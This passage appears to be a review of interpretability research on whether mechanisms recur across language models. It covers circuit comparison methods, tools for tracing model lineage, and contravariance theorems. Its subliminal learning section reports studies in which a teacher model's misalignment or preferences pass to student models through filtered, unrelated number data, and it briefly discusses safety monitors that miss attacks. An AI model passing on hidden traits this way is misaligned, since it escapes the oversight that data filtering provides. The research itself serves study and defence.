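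To try out two of the axes, Trott measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each model processed English stories at 16 points in its training. In a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

$$\frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the token just before it. A head that gives the previous token 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

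The score of the highest-scoring head followed a similar course in every model. It began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens out of roughly 300 billion. A single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, the score started to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The positions of the strongest heads were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers.

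The models belong to one family and learned from the same data, so this is close to the easiest case for recurrence, as Trott acknowledges. The shared timing could reflect the common training recipe as much as anything about language. The experiment also measured only where heads attend. Trott did not disable the heads to see what they contribute to predictions, so the experiment does not test whether they serve the same function in each model.

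Trott argues that even if software could find the circuits in every new model automatically, researchers would still need terms to describe how those circuits are alike or different.

### Comparing explanations without writing them down

It is hard to check whether two models use the same algorithm if nobody can write the algorithm down, which is the usual situation for complicated tasks. Sun and Toneva try to get around this with what they call interpretive equivalence. An interpretation, in their sense, is a human-understandable account of how a model does a task, and its implementations are all the networks that the account fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This suggests a test that needs samples of the implementations but no description of the algorithm:

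1. Find the components of model A that play no part in the task, and alter some of them. The altered copies still do the task in the same way, so they are further implementations of the same unknown interpretation. Do the same for model B.
2. Take two copies of A and one of B. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of the first A copy into those of each of the others, and the reverse.
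3. Record whether the second A copy was at least as close as the B copy. Repeat the comparison starting from B, then run the whole procedure many times.

If A and B share an interpretation, copies of the same model should be closer only about half the time. With $s$ such results in $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In 100 rounds, 100 results out of 200 give a congruity of 1, while 190 give 0.1.

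Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on transformers whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for the permutation task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also gave some indication of how different two procedures were.

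Sun and Toneva then turned to indirect-object identification, a standard task in circuit research. For example, after "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to", the next word should be "Anna". Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia family. Congruity was consistent with these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that, for this task, researchers could study Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B.

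The low score between families is harder to interpret than the high scores within them. Copies of one model share most of their weights, which may make them more similar to each other than to another model that uses the same algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also learned from different data, so they could encode the same steps differently. The earlier circuit studies make it more likely that these two models use different algorithms, but there may be no such studies for a new pair of models. Researchers also need to know which components are irrelevant to run the test, so they still have to find a circuit, even though they don't have to write down the algorithm.

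### How methods create false matches

Some methods begin with a proposed algorithm and look for it inside the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two before adding the third. We run it on 1 + 2 + 5 and on 4 + 3 + 5, then copy the part of the activations that we think holds the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first run. If we are right, the first run's output should change from 8 to 12. The proportion of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

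To make the swap, researchers need a map that locates the first sum in the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, and these maps matched the models to an algorithm for indirect-object identification with 100% accuracy, although the models cannot do the task. Two networks could therefore both match an algorithm that neither of them uses.

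Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide which maps to allow. Researchers who claim that a mechanism recurs should at least report which maps they allowed and how well the same maps perform on an untrained network. The complexity of the map may also be informative, since Pythia models needed simpler maps to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed.

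Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce false matches because text has structure before any network processes it. Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each SAE feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. SAEs on trained and random transformers got similar scores, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, scores fell to nearly chance. This suggests that SAEs can score well on a random network because it usually still gives a word like "dog" a consistent starting vector, which an SAE can pick out.

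The number of different tokens that activate a feature did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Finding a feature for the word "dog" in two models is therefore weak evidence that training produced the same feature in both. Finding a feature that responds to many different animals would be better evidence.

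A coarse description of a circuit can also make different mechanisms look alike. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five language models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the networks that process each token separately), the circuits were consistent within a task, and typically about 89% of the components that mattered for one example belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits for other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Two models could therefore appear to share an "addition circuit" made mostly of components they also need for other tasks.

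Circuits built from individual neurons had the opposite problem. Disabling a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than disabling other circuits, but that circuit typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example. Comparing neurons could miss a mechanism that two models share, because even one model doesn't use the same neurons from one example to the next.

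### How methods create false differences

One network can contain many circuits that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They enumerated every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both aligned perfectly with the network.

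If two researchers each picked one of those explanations, they would probably report different mechanisms in the same network. With enough searching, they could probably also find similar explanations in networks that work differently. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks are very different from large language models.

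In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real language models. In their main task, a run of five words appears twice in a list of unrelated words, and the model has to predict the word that followed the run the first time. They made versions of the task with rarer and more common words, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The extraction algorithm removes a connection whenever doing so hardly changes the output.

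Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for an apparent difference between the circuits for rare and common words. The circuits looked different, and in the four larger models the rare-word circuits were consistently larger. But connections that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency range helped 81–97% as much on the other ranges as on their own. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. These results are evidence against a special mechanism for rare words, which comparing only the diagrams might suggest.

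Most of the variation came from the extraction itself. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same frequency range shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits for different ranges. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The method detected the difference in six models where they had confirmed that the two rules used different components. It could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation among features inside a component.

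The extraction method can matter even more than the inputs. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same tasks and models, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods produced circuits for two different tasks that had an overlap of 0.56. If one laboratory studies a transformer with the first method and another studies a new model with the second, the published circuits will probably differ even if both models use the same mechanism.

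SAEs can miss features that a model represents. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. Yet three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, almost always the most common ones. If real activations are similar, a rare feature's absence from one model's dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. This matters particularly for safety because the most important behaviours may be rare in ordinary text.

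Researchers can control for much of this by extracting the circuit several times from each network, with fresh inputs each time, and checking whether circuits from different networks differ more than circuits from the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues also suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Researchers still need to compare what the circuits do, because a stable difference in structure may not change the computation.

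### Stating a finding so that another model could contradict it

The claim "Language models have previous-token heads" is almost impossible to refute because it leaves open which models have them, how strong the heads must be and what they do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers declare which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, then report their uncertainty and test the explanation against suitable null models. For a claim about recurrence, researchers also need to state which networks it covers and what may vary. The example below extends Trott's finding into a prediction, with illustrative thresholds.

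| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Transformers of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on at least 10 billion tokens of English text |
| Inputs | Ordinary English prose that was not in the training data |
| Level and content | Function: at least one head attends mainly to the previous token, and the model uses it to continue repeated text |
| What may vary | The head's number, its layer and the directions it uses |
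| Method | Average attention over 1,000 sentences, then disabling the highest-scoring head |
| Threshold | A score of at least 0.5, and a larger loss of accuracy on repeated text than from disabling any of 20 random heads in the same layer |
| Null model | The same architecture with random weights, which should fail both tests |
| Contradiction | More than one in ten of the models covered fails either test |

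The null model should suit the claim. Researchers can use a fully random network to test whether training produced the finding, or keep the trained token vectors and randomise everything else to test whether the finding was already in those vectors.

A strict test can also miss a mechanism that is present. When researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the head was inactive. Before counting a failed test against the claim, researchers should check that the method can detect the mechanism in a network known to contain it, such as one of Sun and Toneva's hand-built transformers.

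## Establishing which models are independent

A researcher tests a well-specified claim about a feature on eight language models, and it holds in all eight. Five of the models are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Those five may have the feature only because the base model had it, so together they count as only one example of training from scratch producing it. If the other three models were each trained from scratch, the eight models have four weight origins.

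Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1889 Francis Galton noted that societies which share a custom are not separate cases if they also share a history, because one may have learned the custom from the other. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how linguists and biologists faced the same problem. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1985 that ordinary statistical tests exaggerate the significance of a pattern if they treat related species as independent.

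Suppose a model trained from scratch develops the feature only half the time. If all eight models were independent, the probability that they all have the feature would be 1 in 256. With only four weight origins, it is 1 in 16. The number of independent models falls further if one of the three other models was trained mostly on text generated by another, and again if the last of the three was trained on the same web text as the base model.

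| What counts as a relationship | Separate cases | Chance that all have the feature, if $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0.4% |
| Shared weights | 4 | 6.3% |
| Shared weights or distillation | 3 | 12.5% |
| Shared weights, distillation or training data | 2 | 25% |

The last row is probably too strict, since two models that learned from the same data can still develop different features. A common compromise in statistics is to treat $n$ cases with an average correlation of $\rho$ as worth about

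$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Four models with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth about 2.1. Researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from eight successes, though. They need features that some of the models have and others lack.

How many models count as independent also depends on the claim. Two models trained on the same web text can count separately if the claim covers only models trained on that text, but they should count for less if it covers language models in general.

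Linguists have mostly dealt with Galton's problem by sampling one language per family. This discards most of the data, and the sample may still contain relatives that nobody has recognised. One well-known sample of 50 languages includes Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, which may all belong to a single family. Felsenstein solved the problem by comparing the differences between sister species. Traits they share may be inherited, but any difference must have arisen after they split, so it is independent of changes elsewhere on the tree.

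The same idea works for the five fine-tuned models. To test whether safety training strengthens a refusal direction, the researcher can measure how much each model changed from the base. These changes are separate as long as the developers didn't share fine-tuning data.

### Routes of inheritance

Models lose their independence most directly by inheriting weights, whether through fine-tuning, merging, pruning or storage at lower precision. Shared random starting weights are a borderline case. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) counts two models as related if they started from the same random weights, but not if they only learned from the same data. Random weights contain no learned features to inherit, but they can affect what a model later learns from another model's outputs.

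Distillation is more like borrowing between languages, because something passes directly from one model to another without common descent. Shared corpora act partly as a common environment. Macklin-Cordes and Round give the example of animal species that separately became dwarfs on islands because their surroundings were similar, with nothing passing between them.

Models that share a tokenizer also face some of the same problems. Two models that split "Dursley" into three tokens both have to put the name back together, while a model with a single token for it does not. Developers also copy one another's training recipes, including settings that seem unimportant. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights and data order but a newer version of the training software. The new version lowered the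 learning rate on a different schedule, and the resulting model was much worse at passing a preference to a copy of itself. If two laboratories use the same schedule, a finding that holds in both their models may depend on it.

### Comparing outputs with PhyloLM

Developers often don't document these relationships, so researchers have built tools to infer them. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure from population genetics that compares how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. A model takes the place of a population, a piece of text takes the place of a gene, and the possible continuations of that text are its variants. The method has four steps:

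1. Take 128 lines from tests of mathematics or coding, and cut each off after 20 to 100 characters.
2. Have each model continue every line 32 times.
3. Record the first four characters of each continuation, so that it doesn't matter whether a tokenizer splits "Biden" into one token or two.
4. Calculate how similar the two models' continuations are.

If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of text $g$ that begin with characters $a$, the similarity is

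$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_g \sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2\right)}}$$

and the distance is $-\ln S$. For a single text, suppose one model always gives the same continuation, and the other gives it half the time and one alternative the rest of the time. Then $S$ is $0.5/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35.

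A standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree. For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented history exactly. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, PhyloLM grouped most models with their families. The OPT, Pythia and Falcon families were harder to separate, and Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A short distance may therefore reflect shared training data.

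PhyloLM needs only a model's outputs, so it works on closed models. But chat services often insert hidden text before the user's, so two models given the same prompt may be continuing different texts. Its tree also places every model at the end of a branch, even though the sample often includes a common ancestor, such as Mistral 7B.

### Comparing weights with Spanner

Weights are hard to compare directly, because two models can perform the same computation with their neurons in a different order or their activations in different coordinates. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, gets around this by describing each layer in terms of tokens:

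1. Find the tokens that appear in the vocabularies of all the models under comparison.
2. Convert each layer's weights into tables with one row and one column for each shared token. One such table describes how strongly the layer, given the row's token, would promote the column's token as output.
3. Compress the tables for each layer into a single vector, its fingerprint.
4. Measure how far the space spanned by one model's fingerprints overlaps with the space spanned by the other's, and express the result as an angle $D$.

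Each table has a form such as $T = EFU^{\top}$, where $F$ summarises the layer's weights, and $E$ and $U$ hold the vectors the model uses to read and write tokens. Rotating the model's internal coordinates leaves $T$ unchanged because the rotations in $E$, $F$ and $U$ cancel.

$D$ is 0 if the two spaces are identical and $\pi/2$ (about 1.571) if they don't overlap at all. As a check, Ritch deleted 4 of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. The remaining 24 fingerprints all lie within the original space, so the cosine of the angle should be $24/\sqrt{24 \times 28}$. That gives $D = 0.388$, which matches the measured value.

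Ritch then tested whether the tools could separate 83 documented parent–child pairs from pairs of models by different laboratories. Spanner's AUC was 0.999 and PhyloLM's was 0.912. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Spanner missed only Llama-3.2-1B, which its developer made by pruning a larger Llama model and then training the result by distillation.

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, provides a formal test of whether two models share weights. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's token vectors onto the other's. For related models, that rotation should nearly match a simple reordering of the coordinates, usually one that leaves them all in place. If $t$ measures the match and the vectors have $d$ coordinates, the p-value is

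$$d!\; e^{-t^2/2}$$

The factor $d!$ accounts for the search through every possible reordering. With 1,000 coordinates, a perfect match gives $t = 1{,}000$, but a value of about 109 is enough to be significant. MDIR classified every pair correctly on a public benchmark of model relationships.

### Where outputs and weights disagree

Ritch also ran Spanner and PhyloLM on pairs of models with various known relationships. The two methods use different scales, so the numbers below are comparable only within a column.

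| Relationship | Spanner, median | PhyloLM, median |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 1.565 | 0.441 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Separately trained, same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Separately trained, different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

For separately trained models, Spanner's median is the same within and across laboratories, while PhyloLM's is clearly lower within a laboratory. Models from one laboratory therefore tend to behave alike even when they share no weights, probably because the laboratory reuses data, tokenizers and recipes. They may count as separate cases for a claim about weights, but they are weak independent evidence that a feature arises regardless of the data.

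Spanner cannot detect distillation, since no weights pass from teacher to student. Ritch recommends pairing it with a comparison of outputs, but PhyloLM's result for distillation is not very clear. The students' median distance from their teachers was 0.987, greater than the 0.796 between those teachers and the models the students started from. This difference could easily be chance, since there were only seven cases and the values varied widely. Still, distillation may not show up as a short distance.

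Heavy further training can also hide that a model inherited its weights from another. Spanner's median distance rose to 1.441 for models that underwent continued pretraining, even though they inherited their parents' weights.

Pythia-410M is a more extreme case. Its developers trained it once on their standard corpus and once on a version with duplicates removed. The two runs had identical weights at step 0. After 512 steps they were 0.38 apart, and by step 4,000 the distance had grown to 1.46. It rose only a little more, to 1.55, by the time training ended at step 143,000. Less than 3% of the way through training, their weights were almost as different as those of unrelated models, even though the corpora were nearly the same. Ritch takes this as evidence that Spanner measures lineage and not shared data. The result also means a distance near the maximum can't establish that two models had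 separate starting points. Ritch warns that slightly lower values in that range don't prove shared weights either.

Spanner has other limitations. It ignores the order of layers and doesn't indicate which of two models is the parent. It also works only on attention and MLP layers, so a state-space model like Mamba would need a new version of the method. Nobody has tested it against a developer who deliberately disguises a copied model.

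Comparing models' weights can expose mistakes in the records of their parentage. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found two that conflicted with the weights. Another eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but were much closer to its base version (a distance of 0.003 to 0.004) than to Qwen3-1.7B itself (0.287).

Models built for controlled experiments can also be mislabeled. The PolyPythia collection includes three variants of Pythia-160M that supposedly have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that all three variants' checkpoints from step 1 onwards came from the original's starting weights. They checked rows of the token table that no training text uses. Training only shrinks these rows, so the starting weights can still be recognized in them. The three variants also used the original's data order. Anyone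 who treated these models and the original as four independent starting points would have counted the same one four times.

### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning test what one model can pass to another through outputs that seem to have nothing to do with the trait in question. Cloud and colleagues introduced the design in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated it:

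1. Give a model a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce unrelated data, such as continuations of lists of random numbers.
3. Remove every output that refers to the trait or has the wrong format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. This copy is the student.
5. Fine-tune another copy on the same kind of data from a model without the trait, as a control.
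6. Ask both copies neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found that students often acquired the teacher's trait. These traits included preferences for animals and trees, and misalignment, meaning a general tendency towards harmful behaviour. The unrelated data consisted of numbers, computer code or written reasoning. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but less consistent in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, where it worked for only four animals. Training on numbers did not transmit traits between models built on different base models.

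A small image classifier described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows the effect in its simplest form. The network has the usual outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, with no training on its extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or a label.

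Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the starting weights matter. Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let training move the teacher by a small amount $\delta$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs moves the student by

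$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The component of this movement along the teacher's own change is proportional to

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, copying the teacher's outputs moves the student partly in the same direction as the teacher, whatever those outputs are about, unless the teacher's change had no effect on them. This is no longer guaranteed if the two start from different weights, because the gap between their outputs then reflects more than $\delta$ and the student has a different $J$.

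The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on the digit task and found evidence that the alignment persists there.

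In language models, the teacher seems to pass on mainly a direction in activation space. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along a particular vector, and that training shifts the student's activations along a closely aligned one. When they removed that vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the change along the student's vector, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Students learned even random vectors that had no meaning.

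Two related models can share a direction because one learned from the other's outputs, even if those outputs never mention the associated behaviour. Finding the same direction in both would therefore count as only one independent case.

### How far subliminal learning depends on a shared base

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect in open models, but it was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. The largest effects were for politicians. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the trained student named him in 78%. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

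Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition controls how many directions of change it allows. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks, none when they trained all the weights, and no transfer at all in Llama 3.1.

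*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found a different pattern, with transfer strongest at the lowest rank. A student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for one with all its weights trained. High-rank students also acquired the preference when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights or added much more data. These results suggest that subliminal learning depends on how tightly training restricts the student, and that LoRA is only one way to restrict it.

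The requirement for a shared base has partly held up. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated questions from a copy that was more skilled at counting. A Nemotron model trained on outputs from the same Qwen copy reached 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training could raise Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%.

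Tang and colleagues looked for smaller effects in much larger sets of runs. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The gains below include only those students and are increases in their probability of naming that animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
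| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these effects were statistically significant, so neither a shared base nor shared starting weights is necessary for transfer. But in Pythia, the typical gain was more than five times as large within one model as between two that shared only their starting weights. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. In OLMo, shared starting weights mattered less. There, 48% of students exceeded every control when teacher and student shared a training corpus but not starting weights, compared with 37% when they shared starting weights but not a corpus.

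Transfer between models was much easier when students learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. The teacher's probabilities can include animal names even when the text doesn't. In one pair of Pythia models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained once Tang and colleagues excluded those names from training.

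When one model has learned from another's outputs, researchers need to know whether the two share a base model and whether the student received only text or the teacher's full output probabilities. Filtering the outputs is not enough to make models with a shared base independent. When the bases differ, text alone probably passes on little that a reader couldn't find in it, but full probabilities may pass on much more.

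### Models that make the same mistakes

Models with no known common ancestor can still make the same mistakes. Goel et al. (2025) and Kim et al. (2025) found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates alone would predict (both cited in Tieman and Markou, 2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*).

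Tieman and Markou tried to predict which of 38 models would give the same wrong answers. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, which indicates how much wording and structure they share. They subtracted what the answers' length and characters alone would explain. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, averaging −0.22, but negative on every benchmark. After controlling for structure, differences in meaning predicted no further reduction in shared errors.

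Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure also gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. A safety team that wants a second model to catch the attacks its first monitor misses could use such a measure to choose candidates. Even models with separate weights and different developers can make the same errors, so the team would still need to count how often both monitors miss the same attack.

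## Estimating how many solutions a task allows

Once researchers know which models are independent, they still need to estimate $p$, the chance that another model trained from scratch will have the same finding. Large language models cost too much to train many times, so researchers have to estimate $p$ from the constraints, and the estimate depends heavily on how many different solutions the task allows. Every successful model must have the same set of features if only one set can do the task, but if thousands can, a finding in one model is weak evidence about the next.

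### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Suppose a network only has to tell a circle from a square on a plain background. It could count corners, measure how far the shape extends, or check whether one particular pixel is dark. None of these methods would be enough to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The harder the task, the fewer networks can do it, and the more any two of them should resemble each other. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named this the contravariance principle in 2024.

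Task A is harder than task B, in the sense used here, if every network that can do A can also do B, but not the reverse. A therefore has fewer solutions. Multiplying two particular 20-digit numbers is hard for a person, but a network that only receives that one question just has to store the answer. A task gets harder in this sense when it covers more kinds of input, requires higher accuracy or has to be done by a smaller network. Méloux and colleagues found fewer competing explanations for their toy networks after training on several logic gates at once, which is consistent with this.

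Task difficulty may constrain some levels of description but not others. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks on tasks of varying difficulty. On harder tasks, networks with different seeds were more alike in how their activity changed over time but less alike in their weights.

### A theorem about matching units

Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems. They mainly want to explain why artificial networks resemble brains, but the theorems cover any two networks built from layers of a suitable kind, which compute weighted sums of their inputs and then apply a nonlinear function to each sum separately. One common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

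Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's weighted sums into the other's, without merging any that differ. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Suppose two units in network A have the values $z_1$ and $z_2$, while two units in network B have the values $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The layers are weakly aligned, since a linear map converts one pair into the other, but they are not strongly aligned, because each unit in B combines both units in A.

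This difference matters once ReLU is applied. A's outputs then bend where $z_1 = 0$ and where $z_2 = 0$, while B's bend where $z_1 = -z_2$ and where $z_1 = z_2$. A linear map can't move a bend, so if both networks use these outputs, their next layers can't be weakly aligned. So if two networks are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, the units they use in the earlier layer must match.

A ReLU unit counts as used if its value is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by $m(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of used units in the layer with which any network of the given architecture can bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If A reaches that error and has $d$ units in the layer, then

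$$\text{AxisAlign} \geq \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units that match a unit in B. If the layer has 400 units and the task requires at least 300, at least 75% of the units must match. The other 100 may or may not. If a looser error target required only 40 units, the guarantee would drop to 10%. Widening the layer to 4,000 units without changing the 300 that the task requires would reduce it to 7.5%.

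Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so a second theorem allows approximate matches and subtracts a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the alignment errors in the two layers. A penalty of 0.1 would lower the 75% to 65%. The penalty also depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated for any real architecture, so nobody can yet work out the guarantee for a real pair of models.

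### Zippering

The theorem above assumes that two adjacent layers are already weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi's zippering theorems give a reason why they might be. They begin with two networks that are weakly aligned only at the last layer, as they would be if they computed the same outputs, and work backwards:

1. Each network builds its last layer from the nonlinear outputs of the layer before.
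2. If the last layers compute the same function, they have the same bends, so the units that produced those bends must match.
3. Layers whose units match are also weakly aligned, so the argument applies again one layer further back.

The second step requires every layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates the work of others. Even in minimal networks, the argument fails for some special combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi prove that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of forming one. But training doesn't set weights at random, and they leave open whether it might tend to produce these exceptions.

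Small mismatches can also grow at every step back. If the last layers differ by $e$, the share of units guaranteed to match in an earlier layer $r$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r}$$

where $\theta$ sets how close a match has to be (1 is exact), $d_r$ is the number of units in the layer, and $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step. Suppose each $L_\ell$ is 2. Ten steps then multiply $e^2$ by about a million. With 400 units and $\theta = 0.9$, the final mismatch would have to be below about 0.0014 to guarantee that even half the units match. In a deep network, the theorem may therefore guarantee nothing unless the outputs are almost identical.

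The name comes from an observation by Thobani and colleagues, who trained several networks similar to AlexNet from different seeds. The networks were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinearity, further apart just after it, and close again at the next layer, like the teeth of a zip. We would expect this if the networks use their nonlinear units and then discard what is specific to each seed. However, the observation covers only one kind of image classifier, and small networks of the same design are an easy case.

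### Whether large language models fit the assumptions

The theorems apply differently to different parts of a transformer. Yamins and Nayebi find that weak alignment can spread backwards through the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds, but that individual coordinates of the stream need not match. The units inside the MLP blocks should match, and the attention heads should have counterparts too. If the cyberattack probe takes its input from the residual stream, the theory therefore gives some reason to expect that a linear map could connect the old and new models, but no reason to expect the same direction in both.

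Minimality is harder to judge. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that $m/d$ is often moderate or high, because language models keep improving as they get larger, so the extra units are probably doing something useful. This argument is reasonable but indirect. A trained network may spread a computation over more units than the task requires, and attention heads can compensate for one another, which suggests some redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi propose to estimate $m$ by narrowing layers or removing units and measuring how performance falls. Until someone does this for a language model, we can't say whether the bound would be close to 75% or close to zero.

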